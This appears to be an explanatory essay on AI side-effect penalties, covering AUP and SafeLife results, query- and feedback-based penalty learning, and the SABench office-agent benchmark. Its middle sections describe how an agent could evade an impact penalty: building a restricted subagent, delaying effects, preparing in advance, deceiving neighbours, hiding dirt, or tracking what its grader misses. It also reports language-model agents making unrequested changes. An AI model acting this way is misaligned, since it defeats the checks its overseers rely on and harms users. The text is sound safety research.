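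The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy live cells next to it. It earns 3 points for each live cell it adds to the blue target areas, 1 point for each unwanted red cell it removes and 1 point for reaching the exit, and it loses points if its work is undone. In the benchmark levels, the exit opens only when the agent has done at least half of its task. Green patterns are scattered among the targets. They earn the agent nothing and break easily, and the side-effect score measures how much the agent has disturbed them.

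To calculate this score, the program runs the level for another 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, and runs a copy in which the agent never acted. It works out how far the green cells would have to move, on average, to turn one outcome into the other. Averaging matters because some levels contain spawners, which create yellow cells at random, so even two runs without an agent would end differently. Wainwright and Eckersley insist that a penalty used in training must not single out green cells, because the test is whether an agent can avoid damage that nobody has described to it.

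They trained agents with an ordinary learning algorithm, with and without a simple penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives the average share of the task completed and the side effects as a share of the most that could have occurred:

| Task | λ | Task completed | Damage to green cells | Change to yellow cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | 0 | 48% | 35% | – |
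| | 1 | 42% | 21% | – |
| | 2 | 27% | 13% | – |
| Remove patterns | 0 | 76% | 27% | – |
| | 1 | 70% | 19% | – |
| | 2 | 53% | 10% | – |
| Remove patterns near spawners | 0 | 76% | 28% | 9% |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 23% | 91% |
| | 1.5 | 1% | 1% | 11% |

Without spawners, a stricter penalty made the agent somewhat safer but worse at the task. With spawners, even the mild penalty of 0.5 led the agent to wipe out the yellow cells, because they had not been there at the start. The starting-state baseline caused the same interference in Sushi. The yellow figures of about 10 per cent are what chance alone would produce.

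In another set of levels, the agent only had to reach the exit, passing fragile green patterns and yellow ones that grow back. With no penalty, it succeeded 64 per cent of the time. A penalty of just 0.1 reduced this to 6.7 per cent without protecting the green patterns any better. The agent had no memory and often got stuck in loops even without a penalty, so the task was already hard for it.

### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

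Turner and colleagues then tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks. They could not give every state a random reward, as they had in the gridworlds, because SafeLife has billions of states and the agent would never have learned what those rewards were worth. Instead, they trained each agent in three stages:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the reward for the only auxiliary goal.
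2. For the next million steps, the program learned how well the agent could achieve this goal from different states.
3. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent learned the real task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

Nobody chose the auxiliary goal with green cells in mind. The results below compare the agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

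| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy levels | Higher | 28% as many |
| Remove patterns, easy levels | About the same | About 75% as many |
| Create patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
| Create patterns near spawners | 11% higher | 39% as many |

A simple penalty for changing cells, similar to Wainwright and Eckersley's, did better than AUP on side effects in two of the three tasks without spawners, but earned less reward in all three. Near spawners, the agent with that penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing. The simple penalty treats every changed cell alike, whereas the AUP agent could push a crate aside and put it back with little penalty, because a change that is easy to reverse hardly affects what the agent can achieve.

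Turner attributes the good rewards to the points the agent earns directly for the changes its task requires, which outweigh the penalty for making them. The penalty then mostly discourages changes that earn no points. Turner and colleagues suspect that it also helped the agent learn by accidentally guiding it towards good play, but they did not establish how. In the easy levels for creating patterns, the AUP agent did not begin the real task until step 1.1 million, yet it overtook the agent without a penalty by step 2.8 million.

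This balance holds only for a small λ. In a further experiment on the easy pattern-creation levels, Turner and colleagues varied the value λ reached at the end of training. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the side-effect score.

| Final λ | Reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

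At λ = 0.1, the agent kept 98 per cent of its reward and caused about half the damage. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the damage by a further 55 per cent but the reward by 61 per cent, so the agent was mostly doing less and was no more careful for each point it earned. At λ = 5, it stopped moving. These values of λ are not comparable with the gridworld ones, because the SafeLife formula does not divide the penalty by the scale and SafeLife's rewards are much larger.

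With the default settings, the agent caused 28 per cent of the usual side effects in the main comparison and 52 per cent in this one, although the task was the same. The two experiments used different randomly generated levels and averaged their results differently. Turner and colleagues say that performance seems to depend on which levels the agent gets, so a single percentage from these tables deserves little weight.

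In the gridworlds, adding auxiliary goals reduced side effects without hurting task performance. In SafeLife, the agent's reward fell from 30.9 with one auxiliary goal to 29.6 with two, 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight. The agent also did more damage with four goals than with one. Turner and colleagues did not expect this and could not explain it. They think one goal is enough because wrecking a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, but that doesn't explain why adding more does harm.

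The main comparison also tested agents on the levels they had trained on. When every episode used a new level, the best version of AUP earned about as much reward as the agent without a penalty (32.0 compared with 32.1). Its side-effect score was only 22 per cent lower (3.95 compared with 5.04). *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used unfamiliar levels as its standard test. It uses SafeLife's side-effect signal, which AUP does not receive, to train a separate safety agent that is meant to carry over to new tasks.

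SafeLife has no overseer and no off switch, so these experiments are evidence about Turner's second kind of Go player, whose world is limited to the board. They also show a practical difficulty with tuning. In Turner's theorem, the designer starts with a strict penalty and relaxes it, but within each SafeLife run λ had to increase. If it was too high too soon, the agent learned to stand still before it had learned to play. A rising penalty leaves the agent almost unrestrained early in training, and Turner and colleagues warn that it can make harmful mistakes during that time. Those mistakes do no damage in a simulated game, but a robot that learned this way in a real house would break many objects before the penalty was high enough to restrain it.

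## When pursuing a goal slips past the penalty

An agent that models only a Go board incurs a penalty for winning, though its win harms nobody. A commenter on Turner's 2018 essay gave another Go example of the opposite error, a real change that the penalty leaves out. The agent plays online against the commenter's friend Rohin. With one irreversible action, it has GNU Go, a simple Go program, choose the opponent's moves, while the screen still shows the name "Rohin". The agent can no longer win this game against Rohin, but the penalty may be zero.

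This can happen because of how the 2018 version of AUP defines goals. Each auxiliary goal is a rule for scoring a sequence of actions and observations, and the agent applies the rule only to what comes after the action it is considering. Suppose the rule gives 1 for seeing a won game against "Rohin" on the screen, and the agent would beat the real Rohin 60 per cent of the time:

| | No swap | Swap for an equally strong program | Swap for a weaker program |
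|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating Rohin | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Attainable utility of the goal | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Change that AUP counts | – | 0 | 0.35 |

With the weaker program, AUP does record a change, but it records a gain even though the agent has lost the ability entirely. A penalty on losses alone would be zero in both cases.

Turner replied that this goal involves no check of who the opponent is, with or without the swap. A goal that required such a check before giving any credit would become harder to achieve, and the penalty would reflect that. The commenter answered that the problem would remain even if the goal depended on the name on the screen, because the swap makes the name unreliable. A rule that scored the whole sequence, including the swap, would give the win a low score, which a rule that scores only the later part cannot do. Turner then attributed the example to a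 separate flaw, a time step missing from the calculation, and said he would soon fix both.

Turner's reply is partly convincing, because the 2018 design uses every computable goal. Some of those goals require evidence that only the real Rohin could provide, but their rules are longer and so get less weight. A designer who picks a handful of goals may include none of this kind. The later gridworld version rewards states instead of observations, so a goal can refer to the real opponent if the state description includes who is playing.

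Armstrong described a more extreme case in 2018. A device could control what the agent observes so that the agent's measured abilities stay the same while it pursues its main goal without restraint. By his calculation, the penalty for creating the device would be about the same as for doing nothing. He suggested using goals that refer to the world instead of to observations, which would make AUP more like the coarse variables he had proposed with Levinstein.

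Substitution can defeat other measures too. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising a loss of empowerment, which measures how reliably an agent can bring about many different outcomes. If the agent replaced the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same, so it would receive no penalty when the vase broke.

### Lowering the measurement

With λ at 1, lowering the measured impact by 0.1 raises the agent's total as much as earning 0.1 more reward. The gain is the same whether the agent does less damage or keeps the damage out of the calculation. Turner acknowledged in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that impact measures implicitly give agents an incentive to mitigate the penalty.

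AUP removes the incentive to undo an effect, but the agent can still act in advance to reduce the penalty, which Turner calls ex ante offsetting. Suppose a task is worth 0.9, and the main action has a penalty of 0.6, mostly because people would react to it in ways that change what the agent can achieve. The plan is then worth 0.3. If a preparatory step with a penalty of 0.1 reduces the later penalty to 0.2, the plan is worth 0.6. The stepwise baseline does not prevent this, because it starts from the current state, which already includes the preparation when the agent takes the main action.

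Such preparation may be good or bad. A robot may reduce complaints about its drilling by spreading a dust sheet first, or by giving the neighbours a false explanation for the noise.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe a more direct way to lower the measurement. The agent calculates its impact with its own model of the world, so it has an incentive to alter the model until it believes its impact is low. They think this incentive is even stronger than the incentive to tamper with rewards, and they found little research on it. Their concern applies mainly to agents that judge such a change by the beliefs they will have afterwards, because an agent using its present beliefs would still predict the real impact and so gain nothing from altering its model.

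### Effects that arrive after the measurement ends

An agent can also lower its measured impact by delaying it. Turner's term for this is impact shunting, and it works if the effects arrive after the period that the penalty covers. Krakovna and colleagues point out that Turner's method compares the two inaction rollouts at a single later step, and so misses anything that happens after that step. Their alternative averages over all later steps:

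rollout value = (1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

Vₖ is the attainable utility of a goal k steps into the rollout. If an action reduces this by 0.5 from step k onwards, the rollout value falls by 0.5 × γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, the fall is 0.5 if the damage is immediate, 0.17 if it begins after ten steps and 0.06 if it begins after twenty. Delayed damage is therefore still penalised, but less. With γ = 0.99, the fall for a twenty-step delay is 0.41, though a long enough delay would still make it small.

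One of Turner's 2018 gridworld tests shows how the end of the measured period can affect an agent's timing. The agent planned using a simulator and had to reach a goal without running over a dog. The penalty for each step was calculated as if the agent would then stand still for the rest of its plan. If it entered the dog's path early, this imagined pause would be long enough to put it in the dog's way, so it waited until near the end of the plan, when the pause would be short. The delay was harmless here, but the agent chose it because of the plan's length.

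Naiff and Goel consider judging whole plans over a fixed period instead of single actions. The agent could then undo effects within that period, and the penalty would still not measure later effects. They think this compromise may be acceptable if the period is short. Reversing a recent change usually does little harm, but reversing an old one may hurt people who have since made decisions that depend on it.

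### A second robot

AUP is meant to stop agents from gaining power, and Turner expected in 2018 that building a powerful successor would incur about the same penalty as becoming one. Armstrong showed in 2020 that this need not be true. In his gridworld, a robot earns a reward when any robot first reaches a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, which starts eight moves away. With γ = 0.9, its attainable utility at the start is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. In the simplest version, the penalty uses the inaction baseline and counts only gains, so the robot is penalised whenever it is fewer than eight moves from the red button.

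The short corridor to the blue button passes right beside the red one, where the robot's attainable utility would rise to 0.9. A winding corridor avoids the penalty but takes 28 moves. The robot can also assemble a second robot, or subagent, from parts lying nearby. If assembly took five moves, its options would be:

| Plan | Moves to the blue button | Reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the short corridor | About 9 | 0.39 | Yes |
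| Take the winding corridor | 28 | 0.05 | None |
| Build a subagent that takes the short corridor | 14 | 0.23 | None |

The subagent also passes within one move of the red button, but the penalty depends on what the first robot could achieve, and that robot is still eight moves away. The first robot avoids the penalty only if it gives up control of the subagent. If it could order the subagent onto the red button, its attainable utility would rise to 0.9 and it would incur the penalty.

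The obvious fix is to include the subagent's abilities in the penalty, but that requires defining a subagent. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling down the corridor could also press the blue button, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it chose to turn. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could persuade a person to do its work instead.

The first robot could also avoid the penalty without a second robot. If it could make itself unable to turn, it could walk straight past the red button without ever becoming more able to reach it. A penalty that also counted losses would apply here, because the robot would have lost the ability to reach the button. Armstrong argues more generally that attainable utility assumes the agent is free to pursue each goal as well as it can. Once the agent restricts its future options, what it could achieve no longer shows how much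 it is changing the world.

The choice of baseline affects how much of the penalty survives:

| What the penalty measures | Stepwise baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in the agent's abilities | Fails | Mostly fails |
| Losses in the agent's abilities | Fails | Holds |
| Changes to the world, whoever causes them | Fails | Holds |

With the stepwise baseline, doing nothing never incurs a penalty, so if the first robot stands still after building the subagent, only the construction can be penalised. Armstrong argues that even the construction can avoid a penalty if the subagent would help or hinder the first robot just enough to leave its measured abilities unchanged. Inaction rollouts make this harder because they assume the first robot does nothing, which is what it actually does, so the subagent cannot behave well only in the rollout.

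The subagent also remains partly restricted under the inaction baseline. If the red button lay in the middle of the short corridor, the first robot could reach its auxiliary goal just by waiting for the subagent to step on the button. As the subagent approached, the robot's attainable utility would rise, and so would the penalty. Armstrong describes this as a change from forbidding the robot to gain an ability to forbidding it to use that ability.

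Under the inaction baseline, relative reachability is harder to avoid than AUP because it penalizes losses. In another version of the gridworld, the red button is 15 moves away and the robot has to give its own legs to the subagent, which leaves it immobile. If it also cannot command the subagent, it can no longer reach the button, and its attainable utility falls from about 0.21 to 0. However, Naiff and Goel warn that a very powerful agent could cause great changes and still keep its options open.

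Armstrong acknowledged that the construction stage was the part of his argument most open to criticism. He had shown that an agent could complete it without penalty in some simple cases, and he expected a superintelligent agent to do so in most others, since nobody had proved it impossible. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Flo questioned how much freedom a powerful subagent would have if it had to keep the first agent's abilities constant. That could be difficult with many auxiliary goals.

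The underlying problem is still relevant because *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the two-sided AUP penalty. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which studies how neural networks might learn to care for others, notes that AUP and the future-tasks method protect only the agent's own options.

### Intent verification

Turner first proposed to prevent such tricks with intent verification. An agent pursuing its goal should take only actions that make the goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Actions that serve only to lower the penalty usually fail this test, so he proposed an extra penalty of 1.01 to rule out any action that fails. The test requires a plan divided into small steps, because a broad action such as "go to the shop and buy food" could hide a step that doesn't help.

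Armstrong objected that careful behaviour fails the same test. If the agent's goal is to make coffee, walking round a baby takes time and makes that goal slightly less attainable. Any plan that holds back from the most effective course contains such steps, so the test cannot distinguish genuine caution from evasion. Turner answered that a robot that hit the baby might be switched off before it made the coffee. Armstrong replied that avoiding the baby is then the most effective way to make coffee, not an example of holding back.

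Turner gave the example of a machine that prompts the agent for the number of paperclips to make. The agent enters 1, and the machine prompts it to confirm that it doesn't want more. Confirming is the low-impact choice, but it doesn't help an agent whose goal is to make paperclips. Turner still expected some low-impact plans to pass the test, but left open how many would.

The vase room example supports Armstrong's view. The detour around the vase is worth less than waiting one step and then taking the short route, so the test designed to prevent evasion adds the extra 1.01 penalty and rules out this careful route. With the gridworld version of AUP and λ = 0.67, the route through the vase is still worth about 0.64, so the robot breaks the vase.

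Another commenter asked about a predictable world in which the agent can carry out its plan at any time before a deadline. Starting now is no better than starting one step later, so the first action fails the test until the last possible moment. Turner agreed but did not expect such situations to be common.

For plans made up of larger actions, he suggested a second version of the test. The agent may choose only between doing nothing and the action that would best serve its goal if there were no penalty. This version rules out building a restricted subagent, because that is less effective than pursuing the goal directly. The ordinary penalty should then rule out direct pursuit if its impact is too large. But the vase robot again has to choose between breaking the vase and standing still. Turner conceded that even the first version might be too strict, but he preferred that to a test that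 was too lax.

### The objection that remained

Turner's second answer was the revised formula, which penalises an agent for becoming better able to earn its own task reward. A subagent that kept this ability low would also make the reward harder for the first agent to earn, so Turner thought the trick would be self-defeating.

Armstrong replied with an objection first raised by a forum user, Ofer. The revised penalty is still zero whenever the agent does nothing. Once a subagent is pursuing the reward, the first agent no longer needs to, so it can do nothing forever without incurring a penalty. Building the subagent can also avoid a penalty, if the subagent's restrictions make finishing it on time no better for the first agent than finishing it one step late.

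Turner listed this among the formula's remaining problems and basically agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis that the agent can undermine AUP by restricting its own future actions. He wondered whether some other design would remove the incentive. Earlier objections had been fixable, so he would have been surprised if this one proved fatal. He granted that the problem had remained through all his changes, which was some evidence, though in his view not strong evidence, that it was harder to fix.

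Successful repairs are a weak reason for confidence because all the designs so far share the feature that Armstrong exploits. They compare what the agent could achieve after acting with what it could achieve after doing nothing, on the assumption that the agent remains free to achieve these things.

### What ordinary play would find

One can distinguish accidental evasion from evasion aimed at the penalty by asking what the agent would do if λ were zero. Even without a penalty, an agent rewarded for wins on the screen would have a reason to swap Rohin for a weaker program, because the swap makes winning easier. It can therefore evade the penalty without knowing about it.

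Most delayed harm is accidental in the same way. The agent that leaves the front door open on its way to the shop does so only to save time, and the wind later breaks the vase. An agent may also start another program to finish a job faster and leave it running unsupervised. The penalty may miss some of what that program does, just as it misses what Armstrong's boulder does. But an ordinary helper program is not designed to keep the first agent's abilities constant, so building one would probably incur some penalty.

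When λ is zero, an agent gains nothing by preparing in advance solely to reduce the penalty, or by creating a subagent with carefully chosen restrictions. These tricks arise only because the penalty is part of what the agent optimises. The agent does not always need to reason about the penalty, because training can also lead it to easy ways of lowering it. *RLVP* (2026), which studies how to combine penalties with rewards for results, reports that training on a penalty alone reduced task success to zero in every run. The agents drifted into behaviour that avoided the penalty but was useless.

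An agent can easily learn to do less by trial and error, because each small reduction in activity can lower the penalty. Learning to build a restricted subagent this way is much harder, because a half-built one brings no benefit and the finished one must affect every auxiliary goal by the right amount. The agent would probably need to plan many steps ahead with a good model of how the penalty works. The SafeLife agents didn't plan ahead and couldn't build other agents, so their results are no evidence that AUP would withstand this kind of evasion.

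The experiments on o3 showed that training can make a model's behaviour depend heavily on what it believes its grader rewards. A model that learns to track its grader in this way could also learn which effects the grader leaves out, so a designer may not be able to rely on a capable agent being unaware of the penalty.

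## Asking people which side effects they accept

The penalties described so far apply to an agent's changes whether or not anyone minds them. If Shah is right that objectivity, safety and usefulness conflict, a designer might do better to give up some objectivity and find out which changes people mind, an approach Krakovna favours. She worries, among other things, that most of the changes an agent makes in the real world are trivial, such as shifts in the positions of air molecules, and that under a neutral penalty these could outweigh the changes people care about. Giving the agent less detailed senses would hide the molecules, but might also hide a poisonous gas.

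Krakovna thinks a penalty can depend on human preferences as long as it is easier to design than a full account of human values. On AXRP she called this kind of research "minimalistic value alignment", because an agent that doesn't do exactly what people want could still avoid catastrophes.

### Asking before changing anything

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that asks its user for permission to change features of its surroundings. Some features are free to change and others are locked, and the agent treats any feature its user hasn't mentioned as locked. If it can reach its goal by changing only features it knows are free, it already has a safe plan and asks questions only to find a better one.

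Asking about every feature of a house would exhaust the user, so the agent first works out which answers could affect its plan. It finds the best plan for each combination of permissions and ignores any feature that none of these plans would change. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a carpet. The other routes go through a door, and the robot can shorten them by moving one of two boxes. A third box is never in the way, so the robot doesn't ask about it.

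Suppose the routes take this long, and the robot can ask one question about two features:

| Route | Permission needed | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 10 |
| Through the door, moving the first box | Door, first box | 13 |
| Through the door, moving the second box | Door, second box | 15 |
| Through the door, round both boxes | Door | 18 |
| Long detour | None | 30 |

The robot chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the number of extra steps it takes because it didn't ask a better question, and the worst case is the set of user preferences that makes this number largest.

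| Features in the question | Worst case | Steps taken | Steps after a better question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Only the door and first box are free | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| Carpet and first box | Only the door and first box are free | 30 | 13 | 17 |
| Door and first box | Only the carpet is free | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The other three pairs have a regret of 17 or 20, so the robot asks about the carpet and the door. Permission to move a box would be useless without permission to open the door.

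This method doesn't require the robot to estimate how likely the user is to say yes. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 1,500 randomly arranged grids with ten carpets each. It always found a question as good as the best one from an exhaustive search, and found it faster. They also tested a greedy method, which repeatedly found the plan responsible for the most regret and added all the features that plan would change. The greedy method often did as well for short questions but fell behind on medium-length ones. The researchers scored the questions by calculating regret, so the main results do not show how well real users would answer.

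If the user answers few questions, the robot loses time but does no extra damage, because it keeps treating unknown features as locked. Wrong answers are more dangerous. The paper assumes that the robot's information agrees with the user's wishes, and a careless yes would remove the carpet's only protection. The robot also benefits from a yes, since permission to cross the carpet saves it 20 steps. It cannot influence the answer in this model, but a robot that learned how to word its questions could have the same incentive to influence its user as an agent rewarded with approval.

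A follow-up by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), covers a robot that starts without a safe plan. It tries to ask as few questions as possible, on average, before it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If none exists, it stops work, even if the user would have tolerated a little dirt on the carpet.

### Learning a penalty from feedback

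In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) let the user accept some damage. Their agent starts without knowing its side effects. In one example, it pushes a box across a room and dirties a rug. It collects feedback, trains a program to predict the penalty for actions nobody has commented on, and plans its route again.

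Completing the task and avoiding side effects remain separate objectives, and the task takes priority. The user sets a slack, which is how much task reward the agent may give up to reduce damage. In the vase room, going round the vase reduces the robot's task reward by 0.171, so the robot needs at least that much slack. With any less, it breaks the vase however much its owner objects. A slack is easier to interpret than λ because it is measured in the same units as the task reward. But giving the task priority makes the method unsuitable for safety-critical damage, as *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* acknowledges.

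Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of simulated human feedback on the box-pushing task and on a driving task in which a car may splash pedestrians if it drives fast through puddles.

| Feedback | What the agent concludes | Result when damage was avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties for randomly chosen actions | How bad each action is | Much less damage after 500 queries |
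| Strict approval, which rejects every harmful action | All rejected actions are equally bad | Much less damage after 500 queries |
| Lenient approval, which rejects only severe harm | Mild harm is acceptable | Less effective, since the agent never learned about mild harm |
| Corrections, in which the human replaces a bad action | Every other action in that situation is bad | Effective with little feedback |
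| Demonstrations of the whole task | Its own action is bad wherever it differs from the human's | Damage sometimes persisted despite more demonstrations |

When the box-pusher could not avoid all damage, strict approval did worse because it gave the agent no way to choose mild harm over severe harm. In this case, demonstrations did about as well as most other methods.

Corrections need little feedback, but someone has to watch the agent constantly, and the agent takes silence as approval. If a robot sweeps dirt under the furniture and its owner doesn't notice, the robot records the action as harmless. Approval of randomly chosen actions is less prone to this problem, because the agent asks the human about a specific action instead of relying on her to notice it. As in decoupled approval, the action she rates need not be the one the agent takes. Uesato and colleagues warn that actions not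 taken may be harder to rate, because the overseer has to imagine what they would have led to.

Corrections and demonstrations can also make the agent too cautious. If the owner steers the robot to the left of a vase, it concludes that going to the right is bad too. Demonstrations give it no information about places the human didn't visit. More feedback doesn't help if the agent's description of the world omits whatever makes an action harmful. When the researchers removed the type of floor surface from the box-pusher's description, the agent could no longer tell why people objected to pushing the box in some places but not others.

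Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let the agent choose which kind of feedback to request. The agent considers how informative each kind has been, how much effort it requires from the human and how likely she is to respond. In four simulated environments, this did about as well as the alternatives or better. Corrections again worked with little feedback. Approval needed many more samples but was much more effective when combined with corrections.

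Avoiding damage still raised the average cost of the robot's journey from about 36 to 49 in a city where it could not reach its goal without crossing some grass. A robot that knew all the penalties in advance had a cost of 51. Anand and Saisubramanian assumed that all feedback was accurate and left tests with real users for later.

A small experiment in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) suggests that biased approval can hinder learning, though it tested learning a task, not avoiding side effects. When two-thirds of the feedback was positive, a standard algorithm for learning from human praise and criticism never scored above −18. When half was positive, a modified version achieved a positive score by its sixth attempt. Users also seemed to praise a cuter robot more. If people are equally lenient about damage, a penalty learned from their approval will be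 too low.

People can also give a robot corrective feedback by rearranging the scene instead of pushing the robot, as in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026). Saisubramanian and colleagues rearrange the scene to remove the hazard rather than to give feedback. For example, rolling up the rug protects it even if the agent never learns that rugs matter.

### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

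*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses evidence that requires no feedback. People have usually been acting in a room before a robot arrives, so the state of the room already reflects some of what they want. If a vase is still intact in the middle of a busy floor, people have probably been taking care to walk round it.

Their method, reward learning by simulating the past, compares many possible sets of preferences. For each set, it calculates how likely a person with those preferences would have been to leave the room as the robot found it:

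P(room | preferences) = Σ P(past events | preferences)

The sum covers every sequence of past events that ends with the room in its present state. The method searches for the preferences that maximise this probability, while favouring modest ones, and adds them to the robot's task reward.

Suppose the owner, whom the paper calls Alice, has crossed the room once. She loses 1 point per step and could have taken two steps through the vase or four round it. The method assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the better option, so it makes the probability of each route proportional to e raised to the power of its value.

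| Alice's attitude | Value of going through the vase | Value of going round | Chance that the vase survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mind breaking it | −2 | −4 | 12% |
| Loses 5 points if it breaks | −7 | −4 | 95% |

An intact vase is therefore about eight times as likely if she minds as if she doesn't, and about 64 times as likely if she has crossed the room twice. The robot infers a penalty for breaking the vase and goes round it if the penalty exceeds 0.171 on the scale of its task reward.

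Shah and colleagues compared their method with two impact penalties in small gridworlds:

| Test | Task reward only | Penalty for changing the starting state | Relative reachability | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries without being told | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
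| Pick apples without being told | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The agent with the simplest penalty broke the train to stop it from moving. Both penalties discouraged the agent from using up a battery, although Alice wanted the train to run. Because one battery was missing and the train was working, the new method inferred that she would approve.

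In the last test, the evidence was sparse. Alice had no reason to go near the distant vase, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The robot learned almost nothing from seeing the vase intact, and broke it. When the researchers did not tell the robot where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because it then considered routes on which she might have broken it.

The robot cannot have influenced this evidence, because the room was in its present state before the robot arrived. That is an advantage over asking people for approval, but the advantage would shrink if the robot kept learning from a room it had helped arrange.

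The evidence can still be misleading. If Alice picked two apples in a short time but the robot assumes she had 100 steps, it will conclude that she doesn't care much about apples. The method also misses preferences that people never had to act on. For example, people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there. If the robot infers a task, it may also perform that task instead of the one Alice gave it.

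The original method requires a complete model of how the environment works and features chosen by hand. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced these with learned models and reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single state. This suggests that the approach can work outside gridworlds, but they tested whether an agent could learn a skill rather than avoid side effects.

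### When the penalty and the reward share a mistake

As Turner warned, a penalty based on learned values is a poor safeguard against mistakes in learning values. If the same people provide both the reward and the penalty, one mistake can affect both. For example, an owner who never looks under the furniture may teach a robot that hiding dirt earns approval and that hiding it does no damage.

Turner also argued, in a list of requirements for impact measures that he no longer endorses, that a reliable penalty of this kind would be as hard to design as a full solution to alignment. If the penalty distinguished good changes from bad ones, an agent could maximise the good ones. But this argument doesn't apply to a penalty that identifies only damage. An agent could minimise damage to vases and rugs by standing still all day, so its designer would have learned something useful without learning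 everything people want.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) supports Krakovna's hope that the smaller problem is easier. It argues that people can list a language model's errors more easily than they can specify good answers, and cites a result in which penalising wrong answers alone worked as well as a standard training method. However, the model had already learned from earlier training which answers were plausible, and side effects are hard to list.

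Shah and colleagues' experiments provide more direct support, because prohibitions were easier to learn than goals in their gridworlds. When their method overestimated how long Alice had been acting, it still tended to infer correctly what the robot should avoid, but it got worse at inferring which tasks she wanted done.

Krakovna is not certain that learning a penalty is easier than learning values in general. She told Filan that a separate penalty might also be easier for people to inspect than a single reward function that combined everything. In her slides for a talk, *Measuring side effects*, she left open whether measuring side effects is useful at all, or whether agents could just learn from people to avoid them.

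Lindner and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by having a high impact penalty prompt the agent to ask its designer for feedback. In Shah's last test, relative reachability would have flagged the distant vase, and the robot could have asked before breaking it. The designer would not have to anticipate every hazard, but would still depend on the penalty to detect the change. If an agent built a subagent without raising its measured impact, the penalty would not prompt it to ask.

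## Side-effect penalties for language-model agents

A language model can use software tools to send emails, edit files or run commands. Like the robot beside the vase, it may have to choose between changing something its user cares about and stopping to ask. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks that measure how often agents make changes nobody requested.

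### Unrequested changes in office work

Each SABench task gives the agent an inbox, a calendar and a list of support tickets, along with an ordinary request. The researchers listed in advance the changes the request permits. After the run, a program lists every change the agent made and counts any that are not permitted as side effects. It separately checks whether the agent did what the user wanted.

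In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint, and the reply is the only permitted change. Four of the eleven models tested also added a comment to a related internal ticket. A test that checked only for the reply would have counted all four as successes.

The agents met the user's goal in 89.2 per cent of 2,211 runs and caused a side effect in 15.2 per cent. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8 per cent had a side effect. In about half of the runs with side effects, someone outside the organisation could see the unauthorised change.

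Most of the risk came from ambiguous requests. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, but Alice has sent two with the same subject. The agent has instructions to ask in such cases, so any change it makes before asking counts as a side effect. This happened in 38.8 per cent of runs on the 45 ambiguous tasks, while 8.4 per cent of runs on the clear tasks had side effects.

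The ambiguous tasks also inflate the figure of 12.8 per cent, because they have no goal to check and every run on them counts as successful. On the clear tasks, only 4.1 per cent of successful runs had a side effect. Of the 145 runs on clear tasks that had side effects, 85 also failed the task, so many of these agents were confused and not just too helpful.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of side effects, at 5.5 per cent, and Qwen 3.5 Plus had the highest, at 25.9 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also asked unnecessary questions most often, on 17.3 per cent of clear tasks. Models with fewer side effects did not always meet fewer goals. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met almost the same share of goals, but GPT-5.4 caused side effects in 7.5 per cent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 per cent.

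SABench measures whether a change was permitted, not how large or harmful it was. Zhang and colleagues' robot also relied on permission. But people do not always agree on what a request permits. Three volunteers who judged 106 changes reached no clear majority on 28. Their majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of the other 78.

The researchers also tried telling agents to stop and ask before changing anything that outsiders could see or that the user had not named. On 115 tasks chosen for their difficulty, this reduced the share of runs with side effects from 18.3 to 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.4, from 24.3 to 7.0 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus and from 25.2 to 12.2 per cent for Kimi K2.5. It also reduced the share of goals met by 13 to 17 percentage points.

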